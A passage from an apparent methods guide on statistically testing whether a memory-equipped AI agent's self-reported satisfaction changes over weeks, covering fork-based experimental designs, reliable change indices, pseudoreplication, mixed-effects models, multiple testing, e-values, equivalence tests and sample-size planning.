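The untested copies average 0.3 points less than the forks without test records. The tests caused this remaining difference indirectly, for example through the notes about enjoyable tasks mentioned above.

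The 5.0 in the second row follows from the setup. If the tester restores the week 1 memory and keeps the question, model and harness fixed, everything that determines the answer distribution is the same as in week 1, so the distribution must be too. If the average differs by more than ordinary variation, the model or harness has changed, or the tester has missed part of the memory.

A return to 5.0 therefore confirms that memory carried the change. It doesn't show that the work caused the change, because restoring the week 1 state removes the test records along with everything else added since. Erasing the memory completely doesn't restore the week 1 state unless the agent had no memory then. In the earlier example, a fork with an empty memory averaged 5.2 in week 1, while the agent with its notes averaged 5.0.

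Likewise, a copy that receives another copy's entire memory must give the donor's answers, because the two now have the same model, harness and memory. Comparing their answers is a useful check that the memory was copied correctly, but it doesn't reveal anything new. Exchanging memories is more informative when the agents also differ in some other way.

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) carried out such an exchange in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They ran a simulated social network of 50 agents, all based on the same Qwen 3.5 model. Each agent had a fixed character description and a memory that it wrote itself. At 11 checkpoints over 65 hours, the software copied every agent and gave the copies personality questionnaires outside the running simulation.

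In one world, they added an agent with a strongly authoritarian character, whose questionnaire results were far from everyone else's. They then swapped either the character descriptions or the memories between this agent and 20 ordinary ones. On a combination of 105 personality measures, each swap moved the recipient about 60 per cent of the way towards the donor, and swapping memories had slightly more effect. The two effects overlap, because they add up to about 120 per cent, whereas an agent that received both would be identical to the donor and so would have moved 100 per cent of the way.

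This may be partly because the authoritarian agent wrote its own memory, so any agent that received the memory also received text reflecting the donor's character. All 20 exchanges involved this one donor, and another might give a different split. The effect also extended beyond questionnaires to behavior. When Alisch and colleagues exchanged two agents' memories and conversations and restarted the world, the agents behaved like their donors from the next turn.

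The bug-fixing team can also swap parts of the memory. Suppose a fork with the week 10 notes and the week 1 SOUL.md averages 6.4, and one with the week 1 notes and the week 10 SOUL.md averages 6.0. The week 10 notes alone add 1.4 points and the week 10 SOUL.md alone adds 1.0, but together they add only 2.1. A likely explanation is that both files record by week 10 that the agent enjoys releases.

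Removing the test records is the least exact of these operations, because the labels showing where notes came from become unreliable once the harness merges notes. Deleting lines can also cause the harness to load other lines that its loading limit had excluded. To check for this effect, the tester can delete the same number of unrelated lines from another fork and see whether its ratings change.

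The tester can also intervene during the ten weeks. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* distinguishes switching off writing, switching off reading and clearing the store. An agent that can write but not read still keeps notes on its work, but its earlier notes don't influence them. Suppose untested copies with reading switched off average 5.8 when the tester loads their notes in week 10. The untested copies that could read their notes throughout averaged 6.2, so the repeated reading and rewriting would account for 0.4 points.

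### When a memory comparison can't find anything

Some comparisons between an agent with memory and one without it can't show a difference, whatever the memory can do. In *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, Son, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a system of cooperating agents that stores its reasoning and looks up similar reasoning later. They ran eight comparisons of the system with look-up on and off, using sets of about 100 questions. Turning look-up on changed average accuracy by 0.015, and the 95 per cent confidence interval, from −0.011 to 0.046, included zero.

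Son and colleagues argue that the set-up made this result almost inevitable. Each question came with its own evidence and was unrelated to the others, so nothing the system learned from one was meant to help with the next. They also had to clear the stored reasoning between runs, or the system would have found its earlier answers to the same questions. This left it with only reasoning about unrelated questions from the same run. In the six comparisons they checked, the look-up could have returned something for only 24 per cent of the questions, and for none of the questions in one set.

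A tester could easily make the same mistake with self-reports. Suppose every fork starts from the week 1 state, does one small task, rates its satisfaction and is then deleted. The tester compares forks that can save notes with forks that can't, and finds no difference. But no fork reached a second session, where it could have read a note, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of ten weeks of accumulated memory.

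A test may also show no effect because the memory isn't working. In earlier comparisons by Son and colleagues, the system stored its reasoning but never read it back, so they were comparing two systems without memory. Before concluding that memory has no effect, the tester should check the stored prompts to confirm that the relevant notes reached the model in one condition and not in the other.

Faults can create a difference as well as hide one. Son and colleagues measured an advantage of 37 percentage points for memory on a multiple-choice test when only one of the two conditions used corrected software to extract the chosen letter. With the same software in both, the advantage shrank to one point. In another comparison, the servers refused connections near the end of the run without memory, so 17 questions failed, compared with one in the run with memory. Memory had an advantage of 7.1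 points when failures counted as wrong answers, but a disadvantage of 0.6 points when the failed questions were excluded.

The memory condition ran first in all eight main comparisons, so any change in the servers over time could look like an effect of memory. The weekly tester can avoid this by running the conditions in random order on the same day. The results should list failed requests and refusals separately, since a condition with more of them may look different for that reason alone.

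### Agents that nobody can copy

Users of a commercial assistant usually can't copy it or restore an old memory state. Psychologists who study a single patient are in a similar position and have developed *single-case designs* that compare different periods in one person's life.

In a *reversal design*, the researcher introduces something, takes it away and introduces it again. A teacher might praise a pupil for finished work for two weeks, stop for two weeks, and then resume. If the amount of finished work rises and falls with the praise, the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. The design assumes that the pupil returns to roughly the old level when the praise stops.

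An agent with persistent memory may not return to its old level. Suppose the agent's ratings average 5.0 during five weeks of old bugs, 7.1 during five weeks of releases, and 6.8 when it goes back to old bugs. The ratings may have stayed high because the notes about the releases are still in memory, or because a model update coincided with the first release and the releases had no effect. The reversal can't distinguish these explanations, and waiting longer won't help, since the notes don't fade by themselves.

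Reversal works for anything that leaves no trace in memory, including access to the memory itself. For example, a tester can ask the same question in ChatGPT's temporary chats, some with access to memory and some without, and switch between the two many times in random order, because these chats add nothing to memory. This measures how much the current memory affects the answer, but not whether the relevant material came from the work or the tests. Deleting a commercial assistant's memory is no substitute, because the tester may be unable to restore it for a second comparison.

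A *staggered-start design*, which psychologists usually call a multiple-baseline design, makes the same change at a different time for each agent, so nothing has to be reversed. Suppose four teams each have an agent with the same model and harness but a separate memory. All four agents start on old bugs and switch to releases one at a time, in weeks 3, 5, 7 and 9, in random order. They answer the questionnaire every Monday for 12 weeks. If each agent's ratings rise soon after its own switch, while those of the agents still on old bugs stay level, the releases are the likely cause. A model update in week 6 would probably change all four agents' ratings that week.

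Practice effects would appear as a gradual rise before the switch. They would be easiest to see in the last agent, which takes eight tests before its first release. But the design can't show how releases would affect untested agents, because every agent is tested weekly. If the agents that start later show larger jumps, the earlier tests may have strengthened the effect of the work. Differences between the teams could also produce this pattern, and four agents are too few to rule that out.

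A harness that rewrites the self-description only once a month can make it hard to tell when a change happened, so the tester should leave more time between switches than the harness takes to update the memory. Choosing the switch dates at random also allows a simple significance test, which the next section explains.

### A schedule for the bug-fixing agent

The bug-fixing team can copy its agent, so it can use the stronger designs. The following plan uses 40 copies and assumes that no background process changes an idle agent's notes, so the saved week 1 state can serve as the untested idle group. If one does, the team needs ten more copies.

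| When | What the tester does | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Before week 1 | Fixes the versions of the model and harness, saves the agent's complete state, and writes 30 wordings of the question | Prevents avoidable changes and preserves the baseline |
| Start of week 1 | Makes 40 copies in separate sandboxes, and assigns ten at random to each of four groups: work with weekly tests, work without tests, tests without work, and unrelated work without tests | Separates the effects of work and testing |
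| Mondays of weeks 1 to 9 | Gives the questionnaire to the 20 tested copies in ordinary sessions, and questions forks of the week 1 state with its notes and with an empty memory | Builds up any practice effect and detects outside changes |
| Throughout | Stores every prompt and memory state, and logs sessions, memory writes, updates and failed requests | Helps explain unexpected results |
| Monday of week 10 | Saves the state of all 40 copies and stops their work | Fixes the states for the final test |
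| Mondays of weeks 10 to 12 | Questions 30 forks of each saved copy and 300 forks of the week 1 state, with one wording per fork, no writing to memory, and all conditions in random order | Compares the groups |
| The same Mondays | Repeats the questions on the tested working copies with four altered memories: without test records, without the same number of unrelated lines, with only the notes from week 10, and with only the self-description from week 10 | Finds the part of memory that carries the change |

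The saved states don't change, so the final test can take three weeks and the tester can question the week 1 and week 10 states on the same days. If the day and the wording affect both states equally, their effects cancel out in the comparison, and the limit for ordinary variation falls from the earlier 1.41 points to 0.61 for 30 answers from each state. Differences between copies add further variation, so each group has ten copies.

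On each of the three Mondays, the tester collects 300 answers for each of the four groups, 300 for the week 1 state and 300 for each altered memory. That makes 2,700 per Monday and 8,100 in total. The answers are short and fairly cheap. Most of the cost comes from running the 30 copies for ten weeks and from preparing the tasks, since each copy needs its own version of the code and the same requests from the team.

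The tester should check the week 1 state first. If its scores no longer average about 5.0, something outside memory has changed, and comparing new scores with those from the original week 1 would be misleading. Same-day comparisons between groups remain useful, but they describe how the agents answer under the changed conditions. The tester should compare the groups next, before examining the altered memories, because there is little point in looking for the source of a difference that may not exist.

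The team's real agent keeps doing its normal work throughout. In week 10, the tester can also question forks of it and compare their answers with those of the untested working copies. If the working copies average 6.2 and the real agent's forks average 5.4, the sandboxes have probably left out something that matters, such as real complaints from users, although a single agent could also differ by chance.

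If the team will run all future tests only on forks, it can drop the 20 tested copies, because it doesn't need to estimate a practice effect that never occurs in normal use. It would then need only the saved week 1 state and the 20 untested copies, half on its own work and half on the unrelated work. The tested copies are worth including if people will keep asking the agent directly how it is doing.

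## Deciding statistically whether a change occurred

By the end of week 12, the team has thousands of ratings and has to decide which differences are too large to be chance. Clinicians face a simpler version of this problem when one patient takes a test before and after a treatment. Many of them use the *reliable change index*, or RCI:

RCI = [(X2 − X1) − (M2 − M1)] / SED

X1 and X2 are the patient's two scores. M1 and M2 are the average scores of a control group that took the test twice without the treatment, so M2 − M1 is the practice effect. SED is the standard error of the difference, the typical gap between two scores from someone who hasn't changed:

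SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

SED = √(2 × SEM²)

SD is the standard deviation of scores in a group, and r is the correlation between the group's first and second scores. SEM is the typical error in one score. The 2 is there because both scores contain error.

*Cognitive Sequelae of Silent Ischemic Lesions Following Carotid Artery Stenting* (Huang, Ho and colleagues, 2022) used the index for 85 patients with a narrowed neck artery. The study's 25 healthy volunteers improved on most of the tests the second time they took them, so a patient who improved by the same amount got an index of zero.

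Suppose a group of different agents has an SD of 2.0 and an r of 0.84. The bug-fixing agent's rating rose by 2.1, and the practice effect is 0.5, the rise in the idle copies that took the weekly test. Then

SEM = 2.0 × √0.16 = 0.8

SED = √(2 × 0.64) = 1.13

RCI = (2.1 − 0.5) / 1.13 = 1.41

If only practice had affected the score, the index would fall outside ±1.96 about 5 per cent of the time. An index of 1.41 is inside those limits, so it isn't good evidence of a change. The limits are a convention, though. Huang and colleagues used ±1.0, and by that rule the agent has changed. About 32 per cent of unchanged people would also fall outside ±1.0.

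The formula also assumes that practice affects the controls and the patient equally. In the four-group example, weekly testing added 0.5 points in idle copies but 0.9 in working ones. Using 0.9 in the formula lowers the index to 1.06.

### Measuring the error directly

The value of r depends on who is in the group. Pusswald, Wiesbauer and colleagues (2019), in *Depression, quality of life, activities of daily living, and subjective memory*, gave questionnaires to patients with Parkinson's disease before and after they received brain implants, and to three comparison groups. On a scale of everyday activities, r was 0.27 for Parkinson's patients treated with medication, 0.32 for people with mild cognitive impairment, and 0.85 for healthy people. Based on the same answers, 80 per cent of the patients with implants were classed as unchanged when compared with the medication group, but only 30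 per cent when compared with the healthy group.

Like the reliability coefficients discussed earlier, r has no natural value for a single agent, but the tester doesn't need it. In the simplest case, r = 1 − (error variance / SD²). Substituting this into the formula for SEM cancels the SD and leaves the square root of the error variance. Psychologists need r because they can't measure one person's error variance directly.

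Calculating SEM with r and SD from different groups can give a badly wrong answer. If a tester uses r = 0.84 from the group of different agents but an SD of 0.8 from copies of one agent, SEM drops to 0.32 and the index rises to 3.5.

For an agent, the tester can estimate the error from repeated answers and restored memory states. In the earlier calculation, with 30 answers on one Monday at each end, the difference between the two averages had a standard deviation of 0.72 when nothing had changed. This gives an index of 1.6 / 0.72 = 2.2, which is outside the limits. But this calculation treats the practice effect of 0.5 as exact, when it is an average over some control copies. If that average has a standard error of 0.3, the denominator becomes √(0.72² + 0.3²) = 0.78 and the index falls to 2.05, which is only just outside the limits.

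The error can also depend on the score. Lee, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Practice Effects, Test–Retest Reliability, and Minimal Detectable Change*, tested the attention of 101 people with schizophrenia twice, four weeks apart. For five of the six scores, the size of the difference between the two tests was related to the person's average score, so one threshold didn't work for everyone. An agent that averages 9.5 out of 10 has little room to vary, so the tester should measure the error in both the agent's week 1 state and its week 10 state.

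Conradi, Behrens and colleagues (2020) report in *Assessing Cognitive Change and Quality of Life 12 Months After Epilepsy Surgery* that researchers also disagree about how to calculate the error term. They compared the index with a method that predicts each patient's second score from the first score and other information, and the two agreed only moderately. Copies of one agent avoid part of this problem because they all start at the same level, so no adjustment for starting level is needed.

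### Counting copies instead of answers

A reliable change index (RCI) above the limit shows only that one agent changed. Measuring the usual effect of the work requires several copies of the agent. Suppose eight copies work on releases for ten weeks while another eight work on old bugs, and the tester collects 30 answers from forks of each copy before the ten weeks and 30 more after. The ratings rise by an average of 1.5 points in the release group and 0.4 in the bug group. Within each group, the copies' changes have a standard deviation of 0.9.

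The difference between the groups is 1.1 points, and its standard error is

0.9 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.45

The 95 per cent interval is 1.1 ± 2.14 × 0.45, or about 0.13 to 2.07. The multiplier is 2.14 instead of 1.96 because the tester estimates the standard deviation from only 16 copies. Releases probably raise the ratings more than old bugs do, but the extra rise could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 2 points.

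Now suppose the tester ignores the copies and treats all 240 answers per group at each end as independent, with a standard deviation of 1.2 for the random draws. The standard error becomes

√(4 × 1.2² / 240) = 0.155

and the interval shrinks to about 0.8 to 1.4. This is far too narrow. If the type of work made no difference at all, a tester who calculated it this way would still announce an effect about half the time.

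All the answers from one copy depend on the same notes, so they aren't independent evidence about release work. If a copy happened to have a good week 3 and wrote about it, all 30 of its final answers may be higher. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) makes a similar distinction for models without memory. Answers in fresh conversations may be independent draws from one model, but they aren't like answers from different people. Thirty forks can establish one copy's answer distribution, but they contain no information about what another copy would have become.

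Statisticians call this error *pseudoreplication*. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a formula by Leslie Kish for how much information the grouping costs:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers per group member, and ρ is the share of the variance that a member's answers have in common. If the tester pairs each copy's week 1 and week 10 answers at random, about 20 per cent of the variance in the differences comes from the copy. The design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 29 = 6.8, so the 240 differences in each group carry as much information as about 35 independent ones.

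The same problem occurs in ordinary tests of AI models, where several questions often refer to the same passage of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34.

Some corrections for grouped data work poorly with few groups. *GYROval* reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests that should give false alarms 5 per cent of the time can give them 8 to 12 per cent of the time. Averaging each copy's answers first, as above, is simple and works well if the distribution of changes across copies is roughly bell-shaped. Lin recommends treating results from fewer than five independent models as essentially descriptive, and the same caution is sensible for copies.

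The staggered-start design, in which four agents switched to releases on randomly assigned dates, has its own test. The tester calculates how much each agent's average rating rose after its switch and adds up the four rises. The tester then repeats the calculation for all 24 ways of assigning the four dates to the four agents, keeping the ratings as they are. If releases have no effect, the real assignment is no more likely than any other to give the largest total. If it does give the largest, the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04. With three agents there are only six possible assignments, so the p-value can't go below 1/6, or about 0.17.

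### A mixed-effects model

Averages are enough when every copy has the same number of answers at two points in time. With missing answers, several wordings or measurements every week, a *mixed-effects model* can use all the data and still respect the grouping. For the release study, it could be

rating = b0 + b1·G + b2·t + b3·G·t + c·t + d + w + e

G is 1 for a copy that works on releases and 0 for one that works on old bugs. Time, t, runs from 0 in week 1 to 1 in week 10.

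| Term | What it stands for | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| b0 | Average in week 1 for copies assigned to old bugs | 5.0 |
| b1 | Difference between the groups in week 1 | 0, because all copies start from one state |
| b2 | Change by week 10 with old bugs | 0.4 |
| b3 | Extra change with releases | 1.1 |
| c | How far this copy's change is from its group's average | SD of 0.85 |
| d | Effect of the day | SD of 0.4 |
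| w | Effect of the wording | SD of 0.5 |
| e | Luck of the draw | SD of 1.2 |

The first four terms are *fixed effects*, single numbers that the software estimates. The rest are *random effects*. The software estimates how much they vary, and this determines how certain it can be about the fixed effects. The tester mainly wants b3. (The copies' changes had a standard deviation of 0.9, slightly more than 0.85, because an average of 30 answers still contains some luck.)

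Each copy has one value of c, which applies to all its answers. Without this term, the software would treat the answers as independent and produce the false certainty described above. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of people who used personalised language models every day, included the condition, the session number and their interaction in its model, and let the trend differ between participants where possible. Studies of people normally also give each participant a separate starting level, which copies of one saved state don't need.

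Leaving out the term for wording causes the opposite error, because the software then counts differences between wordings as noise. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions. The standard error of a difference between models was 0.0157 with a term for subject area only, and fell to 0.0130 when a term for each question was added.

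The software can also estimate a random effect's variance as exactly zero, and Mandujano Reyes warns that it then ignores the grouping. With 16 copies, this can happen to c by chance. The tester can check the result against the simple calculation. The standard error of b3 should be close to 0.45, with about 14 degrees of freedom (16 copies minus two group averages). If the output lists several hundred degrees of freedom, the software is counting answers instead of copies.

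The model also assumes that ratings change at a constant rate. If the harness rewrites the self-description once a month, a separate average for each week would fit better.

### Successive weeks

Some effects of the day, such as that of a full bug tracker, last for several Mondays. A common way to model this is *first-order autoregression*, in which each Monday's effect is a fraction φ of the previous Monday's plus a new random amount. Effects k weeks apart then have a correlation of φ to the power k.

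The earlier calculation for one agent assumed that the Mondays were independent, and averaging three of them at each end lowered the limit for ordinary variation from 1.41 points to 0.81. If φ is 0.6, the occasion part of the variance is about twice what that calculation assumed, and the limit rises to 1.04.

Ten weeks of data are too few for a good estimate of φ, so the tester should try several plausible values. Autoregression also suits effects that fade, such as a busy month. A sentence that stays in SOUL.md can affect every later week equally, and the copy's own term c represents that better. With enough copies, the tester can avoid modelling how weeks depend on each other by reducing each copy's series to one number, such as its change from week 1 to week 10. No form of dependence between the weeks within a copy then invalidates the comparison between groups.

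### Several questions at once

A questionnaire with 20 unrelated questions, each tested at the 5 per cent level, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The chance is lower when the tests are related, but still too high. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models, compared every pair, and found at least one false difference 19 per cent of the time.

The *Holm procedure* keeps the chance of at least one false positive across several tests at or below 5 per cent. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. Suppose the questions about satisfaction, interest, workload and confidence give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.20. The limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. Satisfaction and interest pass,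 but workload fails, although its p-value of 0.030 would have passed the 0.05 limit if it had been the only test.

Lin recommends naming a few main comparisons in advance and applying Holm's correction to them. For a larger but limited set of exploratory questions, the tester can control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. This is less strict than Holm's correction, and workload would also pass under the usual method.

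### Looking every Monday

Suppose that every Monday the team tests all the data it has collected so far, and stops as soon as the p-value is below 0.05. Over ten Mondays, the probability of a false alarm rises from 5 to about 19 per cent, because each test is another opportunity to get a low p-value by chance.

Stability Monitor (Leshin and colleagues) uses *e-values* for this problem. An e-value is a number calculated from the data that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. It works like the payout on a fair one-pound bet that something has changed. If the tester stakes the whole payout again each week, the total is the product of the weekly e-values. If nothing has changed, the chance that this total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the tester checks it.

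One way to turn a p-value into an e-value is e = 1 / (2√p):

| Monday | p-value | e-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 31.3 |

A team that stopped at the first p-value below 0.05 would have announced a change on the first Monday, while a team using e-values would have waited until the fourth.

The multiplication is valid only if each p-value is valid given all the earlier data. The safest way to ensure this is to collect new answers every Monday from forks of both the current state and the saved week 1 state. If one set of week 1 answers were reused, any chance error in it would affect every comparison. The method is also slower to detect a real change than a single test at the end, so a team that doesn't need to act before week 10 is better off waiting and running one test then.

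### Showing that nothing changed

Suppose another study finds a difference of only 0.1 between two groups of eight, again with a standard error of 0.45. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.87 to 1.07. Because this interval includes a difference of a full point as well as zero, the study hasn't shown that the groups are alike.

To show that, the tester needs an *equivalence test*. The first step is to choose a margin δ, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The usual method, *two one-sided tests*, then checks separately whether the difference is above −δ and whether it is below δ:

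T1 = (difference + δ) / standard error

T2 = (difference − δ) / standard error

With a margin of 0.5, T1 is 1.33 and T2 is −0.89. To show equivalence with 16 copies in total, T1 would have to be above 1.76 and T2 below −1.76, so the study doesn't show equivalence, and it doesn't show a difference either. With 60 copies in each group and the same difference, the standard error would be 0.16, and T1 and T2 would be about 3.7 and −2.4, which would be enough to show equivalence.

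The two tests don't need a multiple-testing correction such as Holm's. As *Multiple testing* (2026) explains, the true difference can't be both below −0.5 and above 0.5, so at most one of the tests can give a false alarm. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) shows that the procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the 90 per cent interval lies inside the margin. With eight copies per group, that interval extends about 0.8 points on either side of the observed difference, so the study could not have shown equivalence within 0.5 points even if the two averages had been identical.

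*When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot control, sorts its results into equivalent, different and inconclusive by comparing the interval with the margin. It helps to distinguish two more cases:

| 90 per cent interval | Conclusion with a margin of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.4 | The difference is large enough to matter |
| 0.2 to 0.9 | There is a difference, but it may or may not matter |
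| 0.1 to 0.4 | There is a difference, and it is too small to matter |
| −0.2 to 0.4 | Any difference is too small to matter |
| −0.7 to 0.9 | Inconclusive |

The case in the third row occurs in practice. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' scores on puzzles in English and Korean, with a margin of 10 percentage points. Four models had detectable differences between the languages, but none of these differences was larger than 4.8 points.

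Choosing the margin is the hard part. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 percentage points because the gap between its better and worse groups of models was 30 to 48 points. For health questionnaires, Conradi and colleagues describe using the smallest change that patients consider important. Nobody has an equivalent figure for an agent's satisfaction. The team could use the smallest change it would act on, or the smallest change that goes with a noticeable difference in which tasks the agent picks.

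A tester who can't defend any margin can report the smallest one the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) did in its study of what models can report about their own processing. Here that margin is 0.1 + 1.76 × 0.45 = 0.89, so the data can rule out differences of about 0.9 points or more. Readers can then decide whether that is small enough.

### Changes that the average doesn't show

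All these methods can miss a change in the spread or shape of the answers. In an earlier example, the agent's answers changed from 4s, 5s and 6s to equal numbers of 3s and 7s, but the average stayed at 5.0, so the two weeks could even pass an equivalence test on the averages.

The energy distance, which Stability Monitor applies to text, also works for ratings. On average, a week 1 answer and a week 10 answer differ by 2.0 points, two week 1 answers by 0.75, and two week 10 answers by 2.0. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 2.0 − 0.75 − 2.0 = 1.25.

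To find out whether 1.25 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the week labels, as in the random splits described earlier. For two states of one agent, the tester can shuffle single answers if both sets were collected on the same days and the shuffling is only between answers to the same wording. To compare two groups of eight copies, the tester has to shuffle whole copies between the groups, because shuffling single answers would again be pseudoreplication. There are 12,870 ways to divide the 16 copies into two such groups.

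A large energy distance doesn't show what kind of change occurred. It is often clearer to calculate another number for each copy, such as the standard deviation of its answers, the share below 4 or the share of refusals, and compare the groups on that number as they were compared on the average. This also shows whether each copy started giving mixed answers or the copies diverged from one another, for example with half consistently answering 3 and the other half 7.

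### Planning the study

Answers from a model are cheap, so a tester can easily try many wordings, scoring rules and subsets until something looks significant. Lin therefore recommends registering the plan before collecting the main data. For the release study, the plan should include:

- the main comparison (the change with releases minus the change with old bugs) and the copy as the unit of analysis
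- the wordings, the model settings, and the treatment of refusals and failed requests
- the number of copies, and the dates and rules for any early looks
- the margin for equivalence
- the other questions, with the correction for testing several at once

The number of copies depends on how much they vary and on the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5 per cent level, each group needs about

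copies = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD / Δ)² + 1

where the final 1 allows for estimating the SD from few copies. With an SD of 0.9 and a difference of 1.1, this gives 12. With eight copies, the chance of detecting the difference is only about 62 per cent. A difference of 0.5 would take about 52 copies per group, and showing equivalence within 0.5 when there is truly no difference would take about 57.

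More answers per copy help only up to a point:

| Answers per copy at each end | Variance of a copy's change | Copies needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.29 | 18 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 14 |
| 30 | 0.81 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 11 |
| 300 | 0.72 | 11 |

Miller reached the same conclusion about repeating questions in ordinary tests, where more answers per question stop helping once the random variation in their average is small compared with the differences between questions. Lowering the temperature can reduce that variation, but Miller warns that it also changes the model's behaviour and can increase the differences between questions. In one example with true-or-false questions, the variance between questions triples.

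*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) suggests either a calculation like this one or adding runs until the summary statistics stabilize. The second approach can mislead here because the average for one copy may stabilize after 50 answers and still be far from the average over many copies.

The number of testing occasions needed depends on the purpose. To compare saved states, two or three days are usually enough, as long as the tester questions both groups on each day. Weekly measurements are worthwhile if the team wants to know when a change happened. For an agent that nobody can copy, the number of occasions matters much more, and the tester should spread the answers over as many separate weeks as possible.

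The SD of 0.9 has to come from a pilot study, and a small pilot gives a very rough estimate. If five copies have an SD of 0.9, the true SD could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.6. An SD of 1.3 would double the number of copies needed, so it is safer to plan for more variation than the pilot found.

The same calculation shows that the 40-copy schedule from the previous section is too small to detect some effects reliably. With ten copies per group and an SD of 0.9, the team would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.2 points between two groups. It would detect the 0.9-point effect of weekly testing on working copies only a little more than half the time, and it would usually miss the 0.4-point interaction. With 17 copies in each of the two working groups, the team would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 0.9-point effect.
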